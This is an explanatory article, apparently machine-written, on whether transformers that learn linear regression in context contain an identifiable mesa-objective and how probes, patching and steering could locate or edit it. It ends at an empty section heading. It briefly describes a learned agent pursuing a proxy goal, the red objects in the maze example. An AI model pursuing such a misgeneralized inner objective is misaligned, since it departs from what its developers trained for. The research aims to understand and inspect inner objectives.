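# Locating and editing the objective of an in-context learned optimizer

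## What is an in-context learned optimizer, and what could count as its objective?

An in-context learned optimizer is a learning procedure that a neural network acquires in training and then runs on the examples in its input, while the network's weights stay fixed. In the simplest case, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, receives pairs of numbers (x, y) that all fit one straight line, y = ax + b. The input doesn't include a or b. It ends with an x on its own, and the network has to output the matching y. If the pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 5) and the final x is 4, the right output is 9.

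A single pair does not determine a line, so the small transformers in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) got their first two predictions wrong almost every time. Later predictions can be very good. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer from scratch on a larger version of the problem, where each x is a list of 20 numbers and y is a weighted sum of them. Every training prompt used a fresh random set of 20 weights, written w, in place of the slope. On new rules, the network came close to ordinary least squares, which picks the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Least squares recovers w exactly from 20 noise-free examples. The transformer's error (squared, then divided by 20) was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorization cannot explain this accuracy, because even the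 best match among the 32 million weight vectors used in training would have left an error of about 0.2.

*In-context learning* means improving at a task from examples in the input, with the weights unchanged. Language models do this too, for instance when a model translates a French word after seeing a few others with their English translations. The term refers only to behaviour, and *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) counts ordinary least squares itself as an in-context learner.

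To find out what procedure produces the behaviour, researchers have to look at the network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes afresh for each input. A transformer reads its input as a sequence of *tokens*, which are pieces of words in a language model and the individual x's and y's here. At each token's position it keeps one long vector, called the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). This vector begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from the vector and adds a result to it, and the output comes from its final state. Whatever an early layer adds remains available to later layers, unless one of them cancels it out. One trip through all the layers is a *forward pass*.

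*Attention* moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by learned matrices to get three vectors: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The more closely the query at one position matches the key at another, the more weight the head gives the value at that other position. The head adds up the weighted values, transforms the sum and writes the result into the residual stream at the query's position. In the line example, the final x could supply the query, the earlier x's the keys and the earlier y's the values. Since an x and its y occupy separate tokens, an earlier layer must first copy information from both into one position. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) found such a copying step in the first layers of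 transformers trained to continue sequences of vectors.

### When does a network count as an optimizer?

The vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training fits this definition because it searches possible weights for ones that lower a loss, and the paper calls it the *base optimizer*. If the trained network also runs its own search, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion used in that search is its *mesa-objective*.

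Training, rather than a programmer, determines the mesa-objective, and it settles on one that did well on the training data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the inner objective and the training cost only have to agree on that data. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and assorted red objects, the agent may head for the doors or, just as competently, for the red objects.

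Because this definition requires an explicitly represented objective, it excludes systems that only behave as if they were optimizing. A bottle cap could be described as maximizing the amount of water kept in a bottle, but it runs no search and holds no criterion. Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, the one that an observer would infer from what the system does. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and conceded that optimization is notoriously hard to define. The definition may also be too strict for its best-known example. The 2019 paper treats evolution as a base optimizer and human brains as mesa-optimizers with their own stored objective, but it is far from clear that a brain contains an objective as a separate item.

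By this standard, the match with least squares in Garg and colleagues' experiment establishes a behavioural objective at most. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer with suitable weights can fit a linear rule in at least two ways. It can improve a provisional w step by step through gradient descent, which moves w in the direction that lowers the error. It can also build up the closed-form solution,

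w* = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the example inputs, y their values and λ is a constant that keeps the weights small. Someone who evaluates this formula compares no candidates and computes no scores. The result minimizes a loss all the same. So two networks could make identical predictions while only one of them contained anything that deserves the name of an objective, and it is not obvious that a layer performing a step of gradient descent contains one either.

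Later authors use "mesa-optimizer" more loosely. Von Oswald and colleagues apply it to the procedure in their transformers to stress that the network acquired it in training, which is a weaker claim than Hubinger's definition requires. "In-context learned optimizer" has this weaker meaning of a learning procedure that came out of training, runs inside the forward pass and fits something to the examples. Researchers still have to show in each case whether its objective exists as an identifiable part.

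Hubinger and colleagues expected the question to be hard to settle even for a given model, because interpretability was limited and there was no precise general definition of an optimizer. They named networks that learn how to learn as the closest existing case, and the line-fitting transformers are networks of this kind. But Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, considered it unknown whether training language models on text produces mesa-optimization at all. *When Context Sticks* (2026) presents learned optimization as one account of in-context learning, alongside accounts based on Bayesian inference and on pattern-matching circuits.

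If the objective of an in-context learned optimizer is a separable part of the system, researchers could inspect and replace it while keeping the system's competence. This is the hope behind proposals to retarget a network's internal search. There is no such part to inspect or replace if the objective is spread through the whole computation or exists only in an observer's description.

### Four candidates for the objective

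Suppose the earlier line task now has four examples, (1, 3), (2, 5), (3, 17) and (4, 9), and the query is x = 5. The points at x = 1, 2 and 4 lie on y = 2x + 1, but the point at x = 3 is well above it. If the network fits a line to the examples by least squares, it gets y = 3x + 1 and outputs 16.

One thing that "objective" could mean here is the *in-context loss*, the rule that scores a fit. For linear rules in general, Akyürek and colleagues write it as

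Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

squared error plus a penalty on large weights. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and with λ above zero it is ridge regression. A different loss can lead to a different line from the same examples. The sum of absolute errors punishes one big miss less severely than squared error does, so a learner with that loss would settle on y = 2x + 1 and output 11.

The *in-context targets* are the values the fit has to reproduce, here 3, 5, 17 and 9. If someone replaces the 17 with a 7 and keeps the squared-error loss, all four points lie on y = 2x + 1 and the output is again 11.

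The *in-context estimate* is the answer the procedure has reached so far. Here it is a slope of 3 and an intercept of 1. In a language model it might be something like a belief about which task the examples illustrate. Overwriting the slope with 2 just before the network applies it to the query also gives 11.

These edits to the loss, a target and the estimate yield the same number, so that number alone isn't enough to tell which edit was made. A new loss would change how the learner treats every later set of examples. A new target gives the same learner different data, and overwriting the estimate makes the fitting irrelevant.

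The boundary between loss and targets is easy to blur for a mathematical reason. Von Oswald and colleagues write the inner objective of their transformers as

Lₜ(Φ) = Σ ½‖s₍ₜ′₊₁₎ − Φs₍ₜ′₎‖²,

where s₍ₜ′₎ is an element of the sequence, Φ is the matrix that the inner learner fits, and the sum runs over the elements seen so far. Each element serves as the target for the one before it. Regarded as a function of Φ, this objective contains the targets, so new targets do produce a new function to minimize. What stays the same is the rule: take the difference, square it, add up. A claim to have changed "the mesa-objective" can therefore be true of the function and false of the rule. The same paper describes an attention layer, designed by its authors, in which the value vectors are the targets, the keys are the training inputs and the query is the test input. In such a layer an edit to the values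 would be an edit to the targets.

Most people who worry about the objectives of AI systems are thinking of a *goal in the outside world*. There is no evidence that the line-fitting transformer has one. Suppose that x is hours of heating and y is the temperature of a room. The network predicts the temperature after five hours, and it would predict equally well whether the answer were 5 degrees or 50. A system with the goal of getting the room to 20 degrees would choose the x that brings y to 20. It might use a fitted line to do so, but its preference for 20 would have to come from something other than the fit. Drawing conclusions about goals from results about a regression learner's loss, targets or estimate therefore requires further argument.

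All four differ from the *training objective*, the loss that shaped the network's weights. Garg and colleagues minimized the average squared error of the network's predictions over random rules and prompts by adjusting θ, the full set of weights. The inner learner adjusts a and b, or w, or Φ, for one prompt, and those quantities exist only in activations. The network's computation no longer involves the training objective once training ends.

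In these experiments, the training loss and the in-context loss are usually both squared errors, so they are easy to confuse, but they can differ even when training has gone perfectly. If the examples contain noise and the true weights cluster around zero, the most accurate predictions come from a fit that penalises large weights. Training on plain squared error then favours a network that behaves as if its in-context loss included that penalty. Consistent with this, Akyürek and colleagues found that the textbook method that best matches a trained transformer changes with the amount of noise in the data.

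### Probes, patching and steering

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations. For the line, they would collect activations from thousands of prompts, train the probe to output the slope for each prompt, and test it on new ones. Akyürek and colleagues recovered the inferred weight vector this way from late layers, though the encoding was non-linear. Von Oswald and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the next element of the sequence, and these grew more accurate in deeper layers and with longer contexts. They call that element the target, but it is the answer still to come, so the probe tracks how the in-context estimate develops. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe may also compute the slope itself from examples stored in the activations.

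*Activation patching* tests what an activation causes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but inserts the activation from the Eiffel Tower run at one layer and position. If the output moves towards "Paris", changing that activation was enough to cause the shift. Researchers normally repeat the test across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. For the line, they could patch from a prompt with slope 2 into a prompt with slope 5. However, if the weights fix the same in-context loss for every prompt,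 both runs share it, so a patch between them can change targets or estimates but cannot transfer a different loss.

*Steering* changes behaviour by adding a chosen direction to the activations, or by setting the activations to a chosen value along it. It relies on the network representing the relevant quantity in a fairly simple way. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, reports that early layers write some features into small subspaces of the residual stream, from which later layers read them. In GPT-2, one such subspace has only three dimensions, and changing the activations within it changes which position in a list the model picks out. If a direction in the line-fitting transformer stood for the slope, adding more of it should change every prediction as a larger slope would. Steering can also produce activations that no prompt would, which patching cannot do, but a changed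 output may then come from a network pushed outside the range in which it works properly.

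## Where is the loss in a transformer that learns by gradient descent?

A single attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent on squared error. Von Oswald and colleagues published a construction that does this for regression prompts in 2022 and extended it to sequences in 2023. The construction specifies every weight, so anyone can search the layer for the loss.

The transformer uses *linear attention*, a simplified form of the attention in language models. A standard head applies a *softmax* to the dot products of queries and keys, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. A linear head skips the softmax, so the weight on each value is the dot product itself, which can be negative.

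### From the gradient to the attention layer

Take some examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query input u, and let W be a matrix that should turn each x into its y. The squared error is

L(W) = ½ Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Wxᵢ‖²,

and its gradient is

∇L(W) = −Σᵢ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)xᵢᵀ.

Each example contributes its residual, yᵢ − Wxᵢ, multiplied by its own input. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a step of size η from a starting guess W₀ leads to

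W₁ = W₀ + η Σᵢ (yᵢ − W₀xᵢ)xᵢᵀ.

The network doesn't have to output W₁. It only needs the new prediction for u:

W₁u = W₀u + η Σᵢ (yᵢ − W₀xᵢ)(xᵢ·u).

A linear attention head computes something of the same shape,

P Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q),

where q, kᵢ and vᵢ are the query, keys and values, and P is the head's output matrix. The two sums agree if the key is xᵢ, the query is u, the value is the residual yᵢ − W₀xᵢ, and P multiplies by η. That leaves W₀u, which can already be in the residual stream at the query's position.

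Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query input is 3, the starting slope is 0 and η is 0.1. In gradient descent, the gradient at 0 is −(2×1 + 4×2) = −10, so the slope moves from 0 to 1 and the prediction is 3. The attention head computes the same prediction without computing a slope. Its values are 2 and 4, and its key-query products are 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6. The weighted sum is 2×3 + 4×6 = 30, which multiplied by 0.1 gives 3. The correct answer is 6, so one step of this size moves the prediction halfway from 0 to the correct answer.

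### The version for sequences

A regression prompt is divided into inputs and answers, but in the 2023 experiments the transformer receives a sequence s₁, s₂, s₃, … and has to predict the next element. An unknown matrix maps each element to the next. The inner learner fits a matrix Φ to the pairs (sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) seen so far.

Von Oswald and colleagues assume at first that the token at position t has three parts,

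eₜ = [Φ₀sₜ, sₜ, sₜ₋₁],

namely a provisional prediction from a starting model Φ₀, the current element and the previous one. Their Proposition 1 then gives the weights of a head that takes one gradient step. Only two matrix products matter:

```
                        ⎡ 0    ηI    −ηΦ₀ ⎤
value-output matrix  =  ⎢ 0    0      0   ⎥
                        ⎣ 0    0      0   ⎦

                        ⎡ 0    0      0   ⎤
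key-query matrix     =  ⎢ 0    0      0   ⎥
                        ⎣ 0    I      0   ⎦
```

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The key-query matrix has a single I, in the third row and second column. It therefore gives the dot product of an old input, sᵢ₋₁, which is the third part of an earlier token, with the present input, sₜ, which is the second part of the current token.

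In the value-output matrix, the block ηI picks out sᵢ, the target of the earlier pair, and the block −ηΦ₀ subtracts what the starting model would have predicted for it. Together they produce the residual η(sᵢ − Φ₀sᵢ₋₁). Both blocks are in the top row, so the head writes only to the first part of the token and leaves the data in the other two parts intact for later layers. Added up over the context, the head's output is

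Σᵢ η(sᵢ − Φ₀sᵢ₋₁)(sᵢ₋₁·sₜ) = −η∇Lₜ(Φ₀)sₜ,

and the provisional prediction Φ₀sₜ becomes (Φ₀ − η∇Lₜ(Φ₀))sₜ. The layer does this at every position in parallel, each time for a loss that covers only the data up to that position.

### An inventory of the layer

The ingredients of the gradient step end up in different places:

| Ingredient | Where it is | Does it vary with the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of the examples | Keys | Yes |
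| In-context targets | Values, inside the residuals | Yes |
| Input to predict from | Query | Yes |
| Starting model Φ₀ | Weights | No |
| Step size η | Weights | No |
| Squared-error rule | Weights and the linear form of the layer | No |
| Estimate after the step | Residual stream, as a prediction | Yes |

The squared-error rule is the hardest of these to locate because it consists of leaving the residual unchanged between the matrix that computes it and the sum it enters. The derivative of ½r² is r, so a gradient step on squared error uses each residual as it is. The derivative of the absolute error |r| is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of r. A layer that took a gradient step on absolute error would need the signs of the residuals as its values, which no matrix can compute because taking a sign isn't linear.

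No activation holds the loss as a number either. In the example with slope 2, the loss starts at 10 and falls to 2.5 after the step, but the layer computes neither figure. The layer doesn't write out the fitted matrix itself, only that matrix's product with the current input. An experimenter with full access to the activations could read and change the targets, but could not overwrite the rule that scores a fit, because no activation holds it.

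The weights also hold a single step size, although the ideal one depends on the prompt. In the example, a step of 0.2 would have reached the correct slope at once, because 0.2 is 1 divided by the sum of the squared inputs, 1 + 4. If the examples were instead (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, the squared inputs would add up to 10, and a step of 0.2 would overshoot the correct slope of 2 and reach 4.

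### More layers, and a layer that solves the problem outright

One might expect a stack of such layers to fix this by taking several small steps. For sequences it works less well than it should, since each position sees only its own past and the updates at earlier positions rest on less data. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore expect the stack to be slower than proper gradient descent, and their Proposition 2 uses the layers differently. It relies on the fact that the best-fitting Φ, with a penalty on large entries, makes the prediction

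Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ₋₁·Hsₜ), with H = (SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹,

where the columns of S are the inputs seen so far and 1/λ is the strength of the penalty. Apart from H, this is one gradient step of size 1 from a starting model of zero. If earlier layers could replace sₜ with Hsₜ, the final layer would get the exact answer in a single step.

Attention layers cannot invert a matrix directly, but they can approach the result by repeated multiplication and addition. In the one-number example without a penalty, H is 1/5 and the query input is 3, so the goal is 3/5 = 0.6. If z starts at 3 and each layer replaces it with z + 0.1(3 − 5z), its values are 1.8, 1.2, 0.9, 0.75 and so on towards 0.6. The last layer, which is the first to use the targets, multiplies z by the sum of xᵢyᵢ, which is 10. Stopping after one, two, three or four of the earlier layers would therefore give predictions of 18, 12, 9 or 7.5, approaching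 6. The published version adds a momentum term that speeds this up. A penalty would change the 5 to 5 + 1/λ, and the extra constant would again come from the weights.

The attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues designed, with keys as inputs and values as targets, does all of this at once. They call it the *mesa-layer*. For each head h, it sets

Φₕ = the Φ that minimizes ½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λₕ),

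and applies Φₕ to the query. Training adjusts the penalty strength 1/λₕ separately for each head. To avoid inverting a matrix from scratch at every position, the layer updates the previous inverse with each new key, a method known as recursive least squares. This takes only a few extra multiplications per step. On the other hand, the layer has to process positions one after another, which makes it slow to train on current hardware.

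The mesa-layer's loss is explicit because a person wrote it down and derived the layer from it. One component, 1/λₕ, could be edited cleanly. Changing it would make head h solve a different penalized problem on every later prompt, with the same targets. The squared error is part of the layer's formula, not an adjustable setting. Like any closed-form solver, the layer never computes the loss of a candidate Φ.

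### Do trained networks match the construction?

A hand-built layer proves only that a transformer can implement the algorithm. The first evidence from trained models was published with the 2022 construction. *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, an AI Alignment Forum post summarizing that work, reports that a trained linear layer behaved like one gradient step, and that N layers behaved much like N steps on small regression tasks, including on inputs unlike those in training.

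The 2023 study trained its networks on sequences, each with a new random matrix. For a single linear attention layer, the match was nearly exact. The trained matrices had the blocks from Proposition 1, and the layer's test loss converged to that of one gradient step with the best available step size and starting model. Von Oswald and colleagues also averaged the trained and constructed weights in equal parts and lost almost no accuracy. This is stronger evidence than matching predictions, since averaging two unrelated solutions to the same task would usually reduce accuracy.

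Deeper linear networks are harder to interpret. Their weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each head, again with almost no drop in performance. But the resulting formula is convoluted, and the researchers could not connect it exactly to Proposition 2, so the short description of the weights did not by itself reveal an objective.

The evidence for these networks comes from predictions and probes. A six-layer linear network predicted almost exactly as well as six steps of Proposition 2 at every context length. Standard transformers, with softmax attention and the usual non-linear layers, did the same at three and seven layers. The researchers had tuned the constants in Proposition 2 for its best performance, not to imitate the transformers, so curve-fitting does not explain the agreement. However, the agreement is between error curves, and several algorithms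 could produce the same curve.

Proposition 1 requires the current and previous elements to be in one token, and the copying step in the first layer is meant to put them there. In a test of this step, a linear probe on that layer's output at position 50 recovered element 49 almost perfectly but did much worse on earlier elements. In tasks where each element shows only part of the system's state, good predictions require a longer history, and the probes recovered elements 46 to 49.

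In the later layers, the next element became easier to decode with depth. The researchers also probed for Hsₜ, the transformed input of Proposition 2, and it too became easier to decode from layer to layer and with longer contexts. The Hsₜ result is more informative, because any network that ends with a good prediction must make the next element decodable somewhere, but few other methods would need Hsₜ as an intermediate quantity. The researchers concluded that training had found a hybrid method that lowers the in-context loss over the layers while improving the conditioning of the problem.

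A replacement test went a little further than the probes by changing the network itself. The researchers swapped one softmax layer for a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. When the sequence elements had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the network's accuracy, so those layers were nearly linear, as the construction requires. The result also counts against a rival account in which the network looks up the most similar earlier element and repeats what followed it, because such a lookup needs a sharply non-linear softmax. Only the first layer behaved that way, and its function is to copy elements.

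That copying step matters for the objective because, as von Oswald and colleagues remark, once it has paired up the elements, "the mesa-objective function is defined". They then gave the sequence-trained transformers a differently structured task, a regression prompt of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The transformers still paired every element with the next, so along with the n correct pairs they fitted n − 1 false ones, in which yᵢ was the input and the unrelated xᵢ₊₁ was the target. Their error rose before it fell, and it ended up higher than it could have been. Ordinary least squares showed the same initial rise when the researchers ran it on the same overlapping pairs.

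The researchers then trained a single separator token and inserted it between the examples. Accuracy improved considerably, although the network's weights had not changed. The most likely explanation is that the separator broke up the false pairs. If so, it changed the data that the inner learner fits but not the squared-error rule.

### When training finds something else

These experiments don't show how reliably training arrives at gradient descent. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) settled this for a very small case, a single linear attention layer trained on noise-free sequences xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ, where W is diagonal with entries of absolute value 1. They proved that if the initial weights already have a diagonal structure and the first element of each sequence comes from a suitable distribution, training converges to one gradient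 step on squared error from a starting model of zero. Independent coordinates with a mean of zero, such as normally distributed ones, are enough to make the distribution suitable.

The learner that emerges can still be poor at its task. With normally distributed first elements and long contexts, its prediction for each coordinate is on average one fifth of the true value. The reason is again the step size. In this set-up, the right step for a coordinate is 1/x², where x is that coordinate's value in the first element. This differs from one sequence to the next, but training has to settle on a single number. For long training sequences it settles on the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x⁶, which for a normal distribution with variance σ² is

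3σ⁴ / 15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²).

The network therefore predicts x²/(5σ²) times the true value, which averages 1/5 of the true value because x² averages σ². Large values of x pull the step size down because overshooting on them produces large errors. If every sequence instead begins with one non-zero coordinate of fixed size c, the right step size is always 1/c² and the same network predicts correctly. An inner learner can thus have exactly the desired loss and still fail for an unrelated reason, in this case its step size.

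Zheng and colleagues also considered sequences that always start with a vector of ones, and proved that in this case the trained layer does not, in general, perform plain gradient descent on squared error. Simulations in five dimensions produced weights with a strong diagonal and smaller entries elsewhere, which they describe as similar to preconditioned gradient descent, where step sizes differ by direction. So even in a one-layer linear network, whether the textbook construction describes the weights depends on the data. The proofs don't extend to deeper or softmax models.

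A recent experiment found a network that apparently does without gradient steps altogether. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, studied straight lines with a slope and an intercept, using a transformer with two layers and four numbers per position. Least squares then has a short closed-form answer for a query input u:

prediction = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

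where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the examples, V is the variance of the inputs and C is the covariance of inputs and outputs. Linear attention can supply the averages and products, with a mask that keeps the query itself out of them. The difficult part is dividing by V. Hagiwara's construction gets the division from *layer normalization*, a standard operation that divides a vector by its own standard deviation. The first layer subtracts the averages. The second writes V and −V into two coordinates, which dominate the vector and make its standard deviation proportional to V. Normalization then turns C into C/V.

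To test whether a trained network learns this, Hagiwara ran the training ten times and measured how closely the network's normalization factor followed 1/V. The correlation was above 0.96 in two runs and between 0.22 and 0.82 in the others. In the more accurate of those two runs, the output matched the three terms of the formula with coefficients of 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003, and almost nothing else contributed. The average squared error was 0.000058. Gradient descent on the slope alone, with the averages already known, had an error of 0.043 after one step and 0.000061 after four steps at the best step size, which is about as accurate as the network. Two layers are probably too few for four steps, and Hagiwara suggests that the network's small size may have led training towards the closed form.

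This is thin evidence about transformers in general, because Hagiwara analysed one run in detail, trained the network on the least-squares answers themselves and added a penalty that favours sparse output weights. It is still useful for the question of where the loss is, because a network that computes C/V contains no residuals and no step size. Squared error comes in only because C/V is the slope that minimizes it. Several other runs were also accurate, including one with an error of 0.000095 and a correlation of only 0.35, so good predictions were not enough to identify the mechanism that produced them.

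### Can a fixed program have an objective?

According to the Alignment Forum post, commenters disagreed about what the 2022 construction showed. One, davidad, called it "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice", and another, nostalgebraist, disputed this. The discussion under the post focused on Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that an optimizer represent its objective explicitly. Nostalgebraist argued that the trained transformers don't meet this requirement because they can't take the gradient of an arbitrary function, and nobody could redirect them to minimize absolute error. In nostalgebraist's view, each is a fixed program whose output matches a gradient step on squared error.

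He argued that the networks implement "[gradient descent on L2 loss]" as a single unit, rather than "[gradient descent]" applied to a separate "[L2 loss]" (squared error). Someone could perhaps build a similar layer for absolute error, but it would be another fixed program. If a system can count as an optimizer without being able to adapt to a new objective, then every program counts as one, because for any program we can invent a function that is highest when the program does what it already does.

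The derivation supports Nostalgebraist's objection for the linear layer. The layer has no place to specify a loss, and it lacks an operation needed to take a step on absolute error. Hagiwara's closed-form network is an even clearer case. The objection does not apply to the targets, because the same layer will fit whatever values the context provides and so takes part of its objective as an input. Nostalgebraist's objection was to the rule. He argued that if real transformers work out their objective function from the context, this result cannot explain how.

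The post's author saw much merit in defining an optimizer as a retargetable search process, but was unsure where to draw the line. He asked whether a circuit would qualify if the prompt could switch it between gradient descent on three different losses, or if no prompt could switch it but changing one parameter inside the network could. He also asked how much of a circuit someone could change before it counted as a new circuit rather than the old one with a new target. He acknowledged that there might be no clear cutoff, as with terms like "agent".

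The mesa-layer already has an internal parameter of the kind he describes, since changing 1/λₕ moves a head from one penalized loss to another, though only within a narrow family. Hagiwara also cites theoretical work in which transformers set the strength of their penalty based on the context. In the linear layer, someone could replace ηI with a matrix that doubles one coordinate and adjust the Φ₀ block to match. The layer would then take a gradient step on a loss that counts errors in that coordinate twice. But one could equally say that it takes a step on the old loss with twice the step size in that coordinate, and nothing in the layer determines which description is right. A switch from squared to absolute error would be less ambiguous, because it changes how much outliers affect the learner.

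Others in the same discussion doubted that the label matters much. One commenter argued that most worries about inner optimizers concern functions that score real-world consequences, which a regression loss does not do. Someone replied that by this standard training itself would not count as an optimizer. The paper's first author also commented, limiting his claim to attention-only models and the simple problems he had studied. He said he was still looking for a way to test the idea in pretrained models.

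## How can an edit to the objective be told from an edit to the answer?

In the line example, editing the loss, a target or the estimate gave the same prediction, 11, so we can't conclude from a changed prediction alone that the objective changed. An experimenter can tell these edits apart by adding new examples to the context after the edit and observing how the learner uses them.

### The new-example test

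In a made-up case, every input x is 1, so the prediction is the fitted slope w. The context has three examples with targets 1, 1 and 7. The learner starts from w = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 1/n, where n is the number of examples. With squared error (halved, as before), the step gives w = (1 + 1 + 7)/3 = 3. With absolute error, the step depends only on the signs of the residuals and gives w = (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.

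Adding 2 to every target moves the squared-error learner from 3 to 5. Writing 5 over its answer gives 5 as well. Then a fourth example arrives, with y = 7:

| Edit | Prediction after three examples | Prediction after the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | (1 + 1 + 7 + 7)/4 = 4 |
| Add 2 to every target, including the new one | 5 | (3 + 3 + 9 + 9)/4 = 6 |
| Overwrite the answer with 5, which the learner keeps as a running average | 5 | 5 + (7 − 5)/4 = 5.5 |
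| Overwrite the answer with 5, which the learner then recomputes from the context | 5 | 4 |
| Replace squared error with absolute error | 1 | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1 |

The edits that all gave 5 now give 6, 5.5 and 4. The linear attention layer that implements gradient descent is a recomputing learner, because it sums over all the earlier examples again at each position. Overwriting its answer at one position doesn't affect the next position unless a later layer reads the altered value.

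The expected numbers also depend on how long the edit lasts. Researchers often steer at every position. If they set the answer to 5 each time, it stays at 5 whatever the examples are. If they add 2 to the answer each time, the prediction after the fourth example is 4 + 2 = 6, the same as with shifted targets. More examples with x = 1 won't distinguish these two edits, because adding 2 to every target raises their average by 2. Examples with other inputs can distinguish them. For instance, (1, 3) and (−1, −3) lie on a line with slope 3. Adding 2 to both targets gives (1, 5) and (−1, −1), and the gradient step still leads to a slope of (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The prediction for a query of x = 1 therefore stays at 3, whereas adding 2 to the answer would make it 5.

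Another pair of edits is harder to tell apart. If the shift reaches the first three targets but not the fourth, the prediction is (3 + 3 + 9 + 7)/4 = 5.5, the same as for an overwritten running average. The predictions will also match on all later examples, because such a learner keeps only the average and the count from the old data. The experimenter has to look inside the network to see whether the targets or the running average changed.

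A prediction of 1 doesn't prove that the learner uses absolute error either, because subtracting 2 from every target gives −1, −1 and 5, which also average 1. Adding the fourth example changes the prediction of the learner with shifted targets to 2, while the absolute-error learner still predicts 1. But so would a broken network that outputs 1 regardless of its input, so the test needs several new examples. If the fourth target is −1 instead of 7, the absolute-error learner predicts 0.5, the unedited learner predicts 2 and the broken network still predicts 1.

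### Why adding a vector does not change the rule

Ordinary steering is a poor tool for changing a loss, as the same numbers show. At w = 0 the residuals are 1, 1 and 7 and their signs are all 1, so switching to absolute error means changing the layer's values by 0, 0 and −6. In general, a residual r has to change by sign(r) − r, which depends on r, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount to every value.

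In the linear layer, adding a constant to the values shifts the targets. For the targets 1, 1 and 7, a shift of −2 moves the prediction from 3, which minimizes squared error, to 1, which minimizes absolute error. For the targets 1, 1 and 1, both errors give a prediction of 1, but the same shift would move it to −1. No constant gives the absolute-error prediction in both contexts.

An experimenter could compute the signs outside the network and write them into the values one by one. The layer would then take a step on absolute error, but the experimenter's code would supply the new rule. A constant vector could change the rule only if the network could already compute updates for both losses and had an activation that selected between them.

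### When two objectives make the same predictions

Sometimes no set of examples can settle what the loss is. The standard case is a linear rule whose weights w come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ² in each coordinate, with normally distributed noise of variance σ² added to each y. By Bayes's rule, the probability density of w given the examples is proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² / 2σ²) × exp(−‖w‖² / 2τ²).

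The first factor measures how well w explains the examples, and the second is the *prior*, the distribution of w before any examples. To find the most probable w, take the logarithm and multiply by −2σ². Apart from a constant, this leaves

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖²,

so the most probable w is the one that minimizes this sum. It is the loss of ridge regression, with the penalty λ equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Because the logarithm is quadratic in w, the updated distribution (the *posterior*) is itself normal, and the peak of a normal distribution is also its mean. Ridge regression and the posterior mean therefore agree on every possible set of examples.

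*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) uses a regression task whose weights are drawn with variance 1 and whose noise has variance 0.25, so the matching penalty is 0.25. With these values and the earlier targets of 1, 1 and 7, both methods give 9/3.25 ≈ 2.77, and after a fourth target of 7 both give 16/4.25 ≈ 3.76. A network could reach these numbers by descending a penalized squared error, or by combining a prior with evidence, weighting each by its precision, without computing a residual or a loss. The new-example test can't distinguish the two methods because both compute the same function of the examples.

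The same ambiguity applies to edits. If an intervention makes a network behave as though λ had risen from 0.25 to 1, it may have strengthened a penalty, but it may equally have made the network treat the data as four times as noisy, or the prior variance as a quarter of what it was. Doubling both variances would double the uncertainty about w but leave every prediction unchanged. Knowing the training objective doesn't help much either. The mean and median of a normal distribution are the same, so a perfectly trained network would make the same predictions whether it was trained on squared or absolute error.

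Researchers can distinguish some accounts by changing the distribution of tasks. Yan and colleagues trained transformers on tasks whose weight vectors came from a finite set. In this setting, the exact Bayesian prediction uses a weighted average of the vectors in the set and differs from ridge regression. The transformers' predictions were closer to the Bayesian prediction when the set was small or early in training, and closer to ridge regression with many weight vectors and longer training. This rules out retrieval from a small set of memorized tasks as the explanation for the ridge-like behaviour. It doesn't establish that the transformers minimize a penalized loss, and Yan and colleagues describe the behaviour as Bayesian inference with a broad prior.

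### Patches that work by an unused route

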